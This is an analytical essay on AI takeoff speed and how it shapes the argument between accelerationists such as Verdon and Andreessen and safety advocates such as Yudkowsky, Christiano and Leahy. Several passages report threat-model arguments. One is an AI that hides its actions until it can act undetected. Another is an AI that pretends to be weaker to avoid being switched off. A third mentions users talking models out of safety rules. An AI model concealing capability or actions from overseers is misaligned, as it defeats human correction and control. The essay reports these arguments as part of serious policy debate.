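# Takeoff speed in the dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

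## What takeoff speed means and why it could decide the argument

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts, and writers have used categories ranging from minutes to centuries. For decades the question interested few people outside a small circle of statisticians, economists and AI theorists. It now matters in practice because it may explain a good part of the disagreement between people who want to build AI as fast as possible and people who want to slow its development.

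Accelerationists believe that technological progress does far more good than harm and that trying to restrain it has its own dangers. The best-known accelerationist group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants companies to develop technology, including AI, as fast as they can. Its supporters generally oppose mandatory pauses and caps on computing power. Many expect AI to improve gradually, with engineers finding the faults in one generation of systems and fixing them in the next.

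AI safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some think it could cause human extinction. They want governments or developers to slow or constrain the work. Their proposals range from compulsory testing to an international halt, and they disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Many fear a sudden jump from systems that people can manage to systems that nobody can, with few chances in between to correct a mistake.

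### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to foom

The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, supplied the central idea in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Later writers call this loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, recursive self-improvement. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

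In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how long the explosion would take on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the exchange. Yudkowsky's shorthand for his forecast was "AI go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of how their predictions fared, quotes his definition, which begins with "a fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Local meant that the increase would happen inside one AI, which would pull away from the rest of the world by improving itself. Foom meant that this AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades.

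*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson as forecasting gradual change, on the pattern of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. But in *Wrapping Up*, a December 2008 post in which he began to sum up his view, Hanson wrote that history gives reason to watch for a transition, at some point in the next century, to a world growth rate a hundred or a thousand times faster, with the transition itself lasting several years. He rejected Yudkowsky's idea of still faster growth inside a single project. He thought the mathematics behind it was too easy, because anyone can make an equation run to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors affect one another, and the combined result is usually steady exponential growth.

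Yudkowsky later recast the dispute as a question about how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed a symbol from reactor physics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013): k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor goes on to produce. If the equivalent number for AI research is below one, each gain leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If it is slightly above one, AI adds to world growth gradually, causing economic upheaval but leaving people some chance to react; he attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If it is far above one, a single system improves itself over short intervals by rewriting its own software or getting more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

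### Four questions that debaters run together

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French centre for AI safety, distinguishes timelines, which are estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, from takeoff speed, which is how fast AI advances afterwards. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that neither of them knew even the decade in which machine intelligence would arrive, but he was confident that it would advance very quickly once it did. Someone who thinks human-level AI is thirty years away could expect either a fast or a slow takeoff.

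Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff itself lasts. A gradual takeoff (also called slow or soft) lasts years, and intermediate systems visibly change the world before the most powerful ones appear. A sudden takeoff (also called fast, hard, or foom) lasts hours to months and gives little warning. Writers define these terms differently. In a scheme reproduced by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. CeSIA's chapter uses "slow" for improvement over months or years.

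Progress can be continuous and still be very fast. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise, so progress is continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extended in advance, however steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. Yudkowsky's example is the first critical nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, which slowed the growth. If k had reached 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A change of well under one per cent in k therefore separates a reaction that a person can stop by hand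 from one more than a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as evidence about AI, and it isn't, but it does show that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect.

He made the point again in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, because its operators might catch it, while an AI able to hide everything would act. Its ability to hide could grow continuously, and people would still see nothing until a catastrophe. So a claim that progress will be "continuous" leaves open whether anyone would notice the intermediate steps in time to use them.

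The remaining question is how far one developer pulls ahead of the others, which the literature calls polarity. Hanson thought this, rather than speed, was "the real sticking point" with Yudkowsky. He pictured many AI developers sharing standards and content while competing for customers. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project leaving the rest far behind. He reasoned that a project would need a long run of deep insights that nobody else had. Even twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it only a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough. CeSIA expects speed and polarity to go together in practice, since a rapid takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up. But they call for different remedies, because polarity affects whether the problem is who controls a dominant AI or whether competing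 developers can be careful without falling behind.

### Two definitions that somebody could check

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output. Takeoff is slow, on his definition, if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires sustained growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include growth faster than any large economy has known, with several years of it as a warning. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

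Christiano's test is attractive because statisticians could apply it. Yudkowsky objected that output is the wrong thing to watch. He expected growth to stay on its usual course until the world ended abruptly, with no period of 19% or 100% growth. Astral Codex Ten describes his two practical reasons. Regulators delay the use of new technology, so self-driving cars might be technically ready for years without affecting the output figures, while a dangerous AI would not need anyone's permission. And an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could pretend to be weaker than it was. For either reason, the test could indicate a fast takeoff even if the technology itself had advanced quite steadily. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it does not establish that the underlying progress will be sudden.

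Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff more directly by what AI can do. It counts the years from when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily perform all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, and tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority, and that there is enough computing power to run the AI in place of every person who does the work. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% too low, because one success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI would by then already be close to transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion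 a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI at the 20% threshold could add some $10 trillion a year.

He then estimated the duration by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more training full automation requires than 20% automation, in units that combine computing power with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, with anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. Human investment alone would increase the amount of training roughly threefold a year, which gives a takeoff of about eight years. Once he allowed for AI that helps with its own research, his best guess fell to five years, and a simulation over many combinations of assumptions had a median of about three. One run in ten gave a takeoff under ten months, and one in ten gave a takeoff over twelve years. His personal odds, which he called "not robust"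 in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, were about 10% for a takeoff shorter than three months, 25% for less than a year and 80% for less than ten years.

Davidson's work complicates the separation of questions above in two ways. First, he found that timelines and speed are linked. If full automation is easier to reach than people think, it comes sooner, and takeoff is also faster because the distance to cover is smaller and developers can cover much of it by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Second, Bostrom timed the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Davidson timed the approach to human level because he thought the more important disagreement lay there. Davidson guessed that the passage to superintelligence would take less than a further year. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's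 measure and under one by Bostrom's, so two people who accept every number in it may still disagree about whether it is slow or fast.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Much of the dispute depends on whether the growth rate of AI capability stays constant or increases. If an AI system's capability doubles every year, growth is exponential, and after five years capability is 32 times its starting level. If instead the first doubling takes a year but each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, because better AI speeds up the research, the doublings take 1 year, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years, so capability passes every finite level before the five years are up.

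| Doublings completed | Capability (start = 1) | Time at a steady one year each | Time if each takes 0.8 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 years | 4.9 years |

For roughly the first two years, the curves are hard to tell apart. The accelerating one completes its second doubling after 1.8 years, and the steady one after two. Nearly all the difference comes later, so people who agree about the recent past can still disagree wildly about the next few years.

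Economists usually write this family of curves as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability, k is here an ordinary constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. An r of exactly 1 yields exponential growth, and any r above 1 sends the curve to infinity at a definite date. The example in the table corresponds to an r of about 1.32. Nobody takes the infinity literally, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why something must intervene first. The reason bears directly on the 0.8 example. Improvement comes in rounds, because somebody, human or machine, has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next. Capability can only reach infinity on a definite date if the time for each round shrinks towards zero, which is highly unlikely.

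If each round doubles capability and no round can take less than a month, the accelerating schedule holds for twelve doublings, or about 4.7 years, and capability then doubles once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth again, at about 4,000-fold a year. The minimum round length rules out infinite growth, but most people would still call the takeoff sudden.

All of this assumes an agreed unit of capability, and there isn't one. The Forethought paper gives the example of chess programs, which have improved almost linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential may therefore depend as much on the measure as on the machines. An advantage of Christiano's and Davidson's definitions is that they use measures that matter to people outside the field.

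### Crux, double crux and the claim to test

Takeoff speed matters for policy because it affects how much people can learn before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Astral Codex Ten describes both cases. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that a huge change is under way before the danger is extreme, so researchers can study systems just short of human ability and governments have time to respond. In a fast takeoff, powerful AI arrives while most people still think it is decades away, and any method for controlling it must be ready beforehand, without trial and error. CeSIA gives an example from current language models. When users find a way to talk a model out of its safety rules, the developer fixes the flaw in the next version. If the next version were too powerful to modify safely, the fix would have to be ready before that version existed.

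A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose one organiser wants to hold a wedding in the garden and another wants it in the hall, and they disagree about whether it will rain. If the first would move indoors on learning that it will rain, and the second would move outdoors on learning that it won't, then rain is a double crux, meaning that both conclusions depend on it, and a reliable forecast would end the argument. If the second organiser instead wants the hall because a guest has hay fever, the weather is a crux only for the first, and they would still disagree after a forecast of dry weather.

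The claim about AI has three parts. Accelerationists expect gradual progress, pessimists about AI safety expect a sudden jump, and either side would change its policy if it turned out to be wrong about speed. Any of these could be false while the others hold. An accelerationist might expect superintelligence within months and welcome it, and a pessimist might expect a gradual takeoff and still fear the result, as Christiano's case suggests. Both sides might also make the forecasts the claim attributes to them but base their policies on something else, such as distrust of governments or a conviction that humans could not control a smarter machine however slowly it arrived. The third part matters most, because without it the difference in forecasts merely coincides with the disagreement over policy.

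Takeoff speed may not decide the argument. Good predicted an intelligence explosion and urged people to hurry. In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI, and in 2013 he still wrote that a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on the AI's goals. Belief in a sudden takeoff supports delay only if one also believes that the first such AI will probably have the wrong goals. People can also support a restrictive policy without thinking that a fast takeoff is the most likely outcome. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, as Davidson did, may already favour precautions because of that chance.

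Testing the claim against a particular debate, text or policy means checking what the people involved said about speed, whether they derived their policy from it, and whether both sides accepted it as a crux. A statement about timelines does not count as one about speed. A forecast and a policy can appear in the same speech without any connection, so the speaker has to link them explicitly, as in "there will be time to correct mistakes, so rules can wait". The best evidence of a crux is a speaker saying what they would favour if the other side's forecast were right. People seldom volunteer this in the middle of an argument, so its absence proves little.

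In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky both forecast the speed of takeoff, and each man's policy followed from his forecast. Hanson wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for the harm their AIs might do. He expected insurers to test for trouble and slow development where they found it. This would work only if the harms were visible and small enough to pay for. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from weak and unnoticed to all-powerful within a few weeks, and so saw little choice but to work out a provably safe design in advance and persuade developers to adopt it.

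Hanson also wrote that if most of the world shared Yudkowsky's forecast, AI development "would likely be severely regulated, like nukes today". He was predicting what governments would do, not quite admitting that he would support them. Neither man was proposing that the world stop building AI. That demand came later, as did the movement that formed to resist it.

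## The founding texts of effective accelerationism: welcoming AGI while doubting a sudden takeoff

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the movement's theory. In late 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware. Bayeslord stayed anonymous.

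Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with two essays in 2023. He and Verdon want developers to soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. None of their founding texts estimates how long a takeoff would last. Verdon came closest in an interview, where he said he doubted it would be fast.

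### A theory of adaptation with no dates in it

Verdon and bayeslord start from thermodynamics. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy, so the universe favours forms of life that capture more. They regard companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms proves useful.

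The accelerationists would rather let civilisation adjust by itself to each new technology, because they believe nobody can steer it from the top. In their view, planners see only part of it and rely on models that are too simple, and a few corrupt people in the right positions can ruin the whole. In support of this policy, the *Notes* cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. On this reasoning, a market with many different companies should adapt faster than one that regulators have made uniform.

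The theorem also implies a limit that they do not discuss. Let V be the rate at which selection improves average fitness, and D the rate at which a changing environment reduces it. Average fitness changes at the rate V − D, so if D is larger than V, average fitness falls, however freely the population's members compete. Variety raises V, which is an argument for competition, but it cannot guarantee that V will exceed D, and a sudden takeoff could raise D enormously. Their argument therefore depends on AI changing the world more slowly than markets can adjust, though they do not mention takeoff speed.

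Their stated aim is to hasten the "technocapital singularity", which they describe as the asymptotic limit of this process of adaptation. They don't say when it will come or how abruptly. The founders came together over what they opposed rather than over a forecast. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion with Andreessen, Verdon recalled that he and his friends bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has supported much AI safety work. They saw supporters of both as part of a wider class of people who wanted to control others' lives.

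Some of the theory would still hold if takeoff were sudden. The *Notes* declare no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to need non-biological forms to reach the stars. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* objected to the inference that Verdon would accept AI that kills everyone, because he also holds that a world with less consciousness in it is worth less. The commenter thought the main difference between the two sides was whether markets naturally produce AI that does what people want. That question is separate from takeoff speed but connected to it, since markets need time to drive out bad products.

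### Andreessen's accelerating returns

Andreessen (2023) writes about speed much more enthusiastically. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, he wrote that AI was already augmenting human intelligence and "will accelerate very quickly from here – if we let it". He expected productivity to grow dramatically faster and thought people would be able to take on problems as large as curing every disease and travelling between the stars.

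He dismisses the fear of extinction for a reason unrelated to speed. He considers it a category error to suppose that AI will decide to kill people, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argues that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, the machine's own intentions would be no more dangerous after a thousandfold improvement overnight than after the same improvement over twenty years. If he is wrong, a gradual takeoff might only delay the danger. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" a few pages before describing it as mere code.

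Andreessen also asks what would falsify the fear of AI and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Although he doesn't say that progress will be gradual, his demand for evidence in advance makes most sense if it is, because researchers could look for early signs in weaker systems only if a takeoff left them time.

Andreessen's case against regulation depends least on forecasts. He borrows an economists' story about alcohol prohibition in the United States, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers made money from it. He thinks AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out new competitors. His modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers meant to prevent another crisis caused by banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks, he says, are now much larger. He argues that the Baptists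 provide cover for the bootleggers even when the Baptists are right. This is the closest he comes to saying what he would think if the other side's forecast were correct, and it suggests that he would still oppose regulation.

In October, Andreessen (2023) declared in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff", but he did not say how long it would take. He cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, by which technological advances feed on themselves and speed up further advances, and he defined accelerationism as the deliberate effort to ensure the law is fulfilled. He also wanted to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and drive both "to infinity". His remark in the same essay that change happens only "on the margin" is better read as a view of social reform than as a forecast of gradual AI progress, because it comes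 in a passage about taking people as they are and rejecting utopias.

### "One big exponential"

The fullest statement of Verdon's view is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from an interview of almost three hours in late 2023. Fridman asked whether one company might make a big leap in AI, keep its method secret and dominate the market. Verdon replied that he didn't know if he believed in fast takeoff. He did not expect a "hyperbolic singularity", meaning growth that reaches infinity at a definite date, and thought AI progress was "just one big exponential". He said people put money and intelligence into research, the results add value to society, and that value attracts more resources. He compared this compounding to Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

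Later Fridman asked how far away the singularity was. Verdon answered that physics limits growth, so it can't become infinite in finite time. He mentioned the light cone, the region a signal travelling at light speed could reach in a given time, and pictured growth following a diagonal line instead of a vertical one.

Verdon also drew on his own work, having spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter. He said that many people on the other side expect AI to reach human level and then suddenly work out how to manipulate matter at the nanometre scale and assemble tiny robots. He considered this much harder than they think. He argued that an AI needs many samples before it can predict and control a physical system, and that it must get them from nature or from an accurate simulation, which requires a lot of computation. Acquiring information about the world, in his view, always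 takes some minimum amount of computation and energy.

He was tentative in his doubts about takeoff, and elsewhere in the interview he gave a good reason to be. Asked for the probability that AI kills most of humanity, he refused to name one, saying that small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so nobody can predict the future in much detail. This would apply to a forecast of smooth growth as much as to a forecast of disaster.

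### What a physical ceiling leaves open

In his first answer, Verdon treats a fast takeoff and a hyperbolic singularity as the same thing, but growth can be extremely fast and still be bounded. Suppose physics caps AI capability at a trillion times its present level, which is about 40 doublings away. AI would take 40 years to approach the cap at one doubling a year, a little over three years at one a month, and about nine months at one a week. In all three cases growth is exponential and stays within the cap, and almost anyone would call the last a sudden takeoff.

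The light cone is an especially loose limit. Light travels about 63,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in a year, so its speed would hardly slow a year-long takeoff on one planet. The movement's own ambitions also require a high ceiling on growth. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. The scale's first milestone is a power supply equal to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, roughly nine thousand times what humanity uses now.

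Verdon's account of why progress compounds doesn't establish an ordinary exponential either, which would require r to be exactly 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. He describes a loop in which successful research attracts more people, money and intelligence to research. Whether that loop produces an r above 1 depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which he doesn't estimate. Andreessen's preferred law, the law of accelerating returns, implies that the growth rate itself rises. The movement's two best-known writers therefore seem to describe different curves, and neither mentions a disagreement in his text.

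"One big exponential" also fits awkwardly with what Verdon hopes AI will do. The economy already grows roughly exponentially, so if AI only kept it on that path, there would be no takeoff by Paul Christiano's output test. Yet an e/acc blog post that Fridman read aloud in the interview calls AGI the greatest force multiplier in human history. To be that, AI would have to speed up growth, and takeoff speed is largely a matter of how abruptly this happens. Verdon might answer that his exponential describes AI capability, not output, but he would still need to say how short its doubling time is.

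The argument about data is stronger because it concerns the rate of progress rather than its final limit. If an AI must wait for cells to grow or materials to fail, extra intelligence will save only part of the time. But the argument applies mainly to the physical sciences. An AI that works on software can run many of its experiments on a computer and may get results within hours. It could become much better at programming or AI research while still being slow to design nanorobots. Verdon gives no figure for the minimum cost of information, so he shows only that it is above zero, not that it adds years.

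### Did Verdon's policy follow from his forecast?

Right after doubting fast takeoff, Verdon said that his priority was to keep the capabilities of different developers roughly balanced. If open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, stays close behind the leading companies, none of them can pull away and dominate the market. Fridman objected that AGI might resemble the atomic bomb, with engineering barriers so high that only one party could build it. Verdon replied that his movement was trying to avoid that outcome. He therefore recommended open source partly as protection against a runaway leader, rather than arguing that it is safe because progress will be gradual.

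But whether the protection works depends on speed. Suppose open-source developers are always three months behind the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as they are. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable and might well be able to do things that they cannot stop.

Verdon's approach to safety is to hold whoever deploys an AI system liable for what it does and to let the market select for AI that does what people want, since he thinks buyers will avoid unreliable products. He compared this process to the domestication of wolves. Like Robin Hanson's insurance scheme, it can deal only with harm that is visible and survivable. Lawsuits may also be too slow. If a case lasts three years and capability doubles annually, the newest systems will be eight times as capable as the one in dispute by the time the court rules. With monthly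 doubling they would be almost 70 billion times as capable, an absurd figure that mainly shows how poorly lawsuits would work if AI improved that fast.

Fridman then read Verdon four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers who worry about rapid AI development. They wanted access to AI laboratories for independent auditors, a third of AI research funding for safety, compulsory safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon already supported liability, and he expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want proof of reliability. He rejected the fixed share of funding as arbitrary. His main worry was that government and the largest companies would grow too close and form an AI cartel. He did not argue that slow progress would make any of the four proposals unnecessary.

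Verdon's worry about concentrated power is the main reason to doubt that his position depends on takeoff speed. He considers the concentration of AI in a few hands one of the biggest existential risks, and says there is far better historical evidence for it than for a machine uprising. He also calls safety "the perfect cover" for centralising power. A sudden takeoff would make whoever controlled AI more powerful, so learning that one was coming might strengthen his objection to central control of AI. But it might also persuade him that markets would react too slowly. Fridman never asked him which consideration would outweigh the other. Verdon defended his position again in a debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy in February 2024.

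### Which combinations of beliefs are consistent

Expecting AGI soon is consistent with expecting gradual change afterwards. Kurzweil, whom Andreessen lists among the "patron saints" of his philosophy, has long forecast human-level AI for 2029 and a singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Verdon's argument about data is one reason the interval might be long. On this view, the early years of AGI would bring useful assistants and faster research, while factories, hospitals and laws would change at a pace people could follow.

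One can also consistently celebrate a singularity without expecting one on any particular date. An asymptotic limit is something a process approaches, and the *Notes* can call for civilisation to move towards it for as long as physics allows. A thorough post-humanist could expect an abrupt takeoff and still welcome it, but could not then reassure critics that people will have time to correct mistakes.

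The beliefs conflict when someone claims that AGI is imminent and will transform the world within a few years, but that institutions will still have plenty of time to react. Andreessen's moral argument can easily lead to this conflict. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". His argument is stronger if AI will do a lot of good in its first years, because a year's delay then does more harm. But to do that much good so quickly, AI would have to change medicine and industry quickly too, leaving courts and customers less time to find its faults. A gradual takeoff gives them that time, but a year's delay then postpones a smaller near-term benefit.

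In medicine, the dangers of AI seem more likely to arrive suddenly and the benefits gradually, since a new drug needs trials and approval while a criminal with a dangerous model needs neither. An accelerationist who tried to escape the conflict by arguing the reverse would therefore have a weak case. A better reply is that AI will help the defenders as well. Courts and companies could use it to find faults faster, and rival systems could check one another. This is close to Verdon's idea of an equilibrium between competing powers, and it may be right. But the defenders would need systems nearly as capable as the ones they are defending against, and short doubling times make that harder.

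Neither Verdon nor Andreessen clearly makes all of the inconsistent claims. Andreessen promises very rapid change, but his reassurance about AI doesn't depend on a slow takeoff. Verdon doubts a fast takeoff but says little about when AGI will come, and he dislikes the term "AGI" because it takes human intelligence as the standard. The tension is clearest when the movement's supporters combine Andreessen's promises with Verdon's reassurance.

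### People who expect an explosion and want to hurry

The British philosopher Nick Land, who supplied part of the movement's vocabulary, is not a gradualist. The *Notes* credit him in a footnote with the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. In his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, Land described the Earth as already captured by a technocapital singularity. He thought this process, which began with Renaissance trade and navigation, was now running out of control and that nothing human would survive the near future.

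Land's acceleration is a positive feedback loop, in which each advance in technology and commerce speeds up the next. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) he argued that the loop was destroying society's ability to make decisions, because deliberation takes longer than events now allow. This contradicts the hope that institutions will fix problems as they appear. Land doesn't say how long the final phase will last, and a loop that started in the Renaissance could be called slow for most of its history. He also doesn't offer a policy in the ordinary sense, since he doubts that anyone could carry one out. But he embraces the process even though he expects it to outrun human control, so he can't be relying on a gentle takeoff.

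Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, makes a far more concrete argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about the same amount. Extending these trends, he found it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

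By the time the explosion begins, companies would own enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps a hundred million human researchers working day and night. Aschenbrenner thought they might compress a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. He considered several possible obstacles, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, and concluded that they would probably slow the explosion without stopping it.

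He based his policy proposals on this forecast. If a year of automated research is worth a decade of ordinary research, a country a few months ahead could gain a decisive military advantage, and he wanted the United States to have that lead over China. He therefore called for a rapid build-up of power plants and chip clusters in America and much stricter secrecy in the laboratories. He also expected the government to take charge of an AGI project before the end of the decade.

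Takeoff speed matters much more to Aschenbrenner's argument than to Verdon's. If progress were gradual, a lead of a few months would be worth much less, and there would be much less reason to hurry. The forecast also affects what kind of acceleration he wants. He favors a state project with guarded secrets, whereas Verdon wants open source and a separation of AI and state. Aschenbrenner also worries about losing control during the intelligence explosion. One of his reasons for wanting a comfortable lead is that the United States could then use part of it to work on safety in the most dangerous months, perhaps slowing down to do so.

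In the same series he accused e/acc supporters of denying AGI in order to deny its risks, as though the technology would produce only clever chatbots, and he called them the real stagnationists. The charge is unfair to Verdon, who wants intelligence to spread beyond the solar system, but it does fit the gradualist reassurance when taken to an extreme.

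## George Hotz against Connor Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023

Fridman never asked Verdon what he would want if takeoff turned out to be sudden, but a few months earlier two AI safety advocates had put versions of that question to another accelerationist, George Hotz. Hotz became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, and Sony later sued him for breaking the security of its PlayStation 3. He then founded comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, and tiny corp, which builds computers for AI. Hotz says he doesn't belong to e/acc, but he thought the only real ways forward with AI were to give up technology and live in the woods or to follow something like effective accelerationism.

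Hotz first debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety start-up Conjecture. They argued for 90 minutes in early August 2023, with the podcaster Tim Scarfe moderating. Hotz then debated Yudkowsky live on Twitter and YouTube, with Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Glasp's listing of the video, *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), gives the date as 15 August, and Hotz wrote about the debate on his blog the next day.

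### Leahy's "soft" takeoff

Hotz opened his debate with Leahy by forecasting that machines would overtake people. He said people had changed little between 1980 and 2020, while computers had gone from the Apple II to a laptop thousands of times more powerful. If both trends continued, machines would reach human level, and he saw no reason for them to stop there. He expected their ability to rise continuously, with no step at which a machine suddenly becomes intelligent.

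After about 32 minutes he asked Leahy whether there would be a hard takeoff. Leahy said he didn't know. He thought it unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and he described one of a few ways it could happen. Someone, or an AI, might find an algorithm so much better than present ones that a mobile phone could run a human-level mind. The world's existing chips would then be worth thousands or millions of times more than anyone had thought. Writers on takeoff call this a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that lets AI jump ahead once a better algorithm appears.

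Hotz agreed that this was the most plausible route but still doubted it. From running a company, he had learned that discoveries take years to become products. Korean researchers had claimed a few weeks earlier to have made a superconductor from lead and copper, and Hotz said that even if such a discovery were real, factories might need ten years to make the material at scale. He also argued that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, citing algorithms for splitting large numbers into prime factors. He said he would be shocked if a hidden improvement of a millionfold or a billionfold remained to be found.

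The argument that products lag discoveries applies much better to superconductors than to algorithms. A new material needs factories, but a new algorithm runs on chips that companies already own, and its discoverer can copy it in seconds. Hospitals and banks might still take years to adopt the resulting AI, but the danger Leahy had in mind did not depend on their adopting it.

The history of hardware and software is better evidence, but it describes research done by people. A year later, Aschenbrenner accepted much the same premise and still forecast an explosion because he expected automated researchers to speed up work on algorithms. So the past rate can show how large a gain to expect from human researchers, but it can't settle what happens when AI does the research.

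Leahy then said that a hard takeoff was definitely not his main scenario. He described one that he would call soft but that Hotz might call hard. He likes to define AGI as whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and has much the same structure, he argued, yet chimpanzees don't get a third of the way to the Moon. Evolution made a primate brain three or four times larger, with some small adjustments, and the resulting species went from almost no technology to space travel in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Leahy could imagine something similar happening with AI.

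His analogy is about a threshold in ability, where a modest increase in size has an enormous effect. It is much weaker evidence about how long the change would take. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six or seven million years ago, and modern humans then spent most of their 300,000 years without farming or writing. Leahy observed later in the debate that a person born 10,000 years ago was genetically much like one born today, and that what differed was knowledge and ways of reasoning that took thousands of years to develop. An AI might also need a long period of learning after it crossed the threshold, or it might need very little because it could read everything humans have already written. If a company crossed the threshold in one training run and the AI learned quickly, most people would call the takeoff sudden.

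Hotz said he agreed, although he had begun by denying that there would be a step and Leahy had just described one. Neither man mentioned the conflict. They agreed that a hard takeoff was unlikely partly because they used the term differently.

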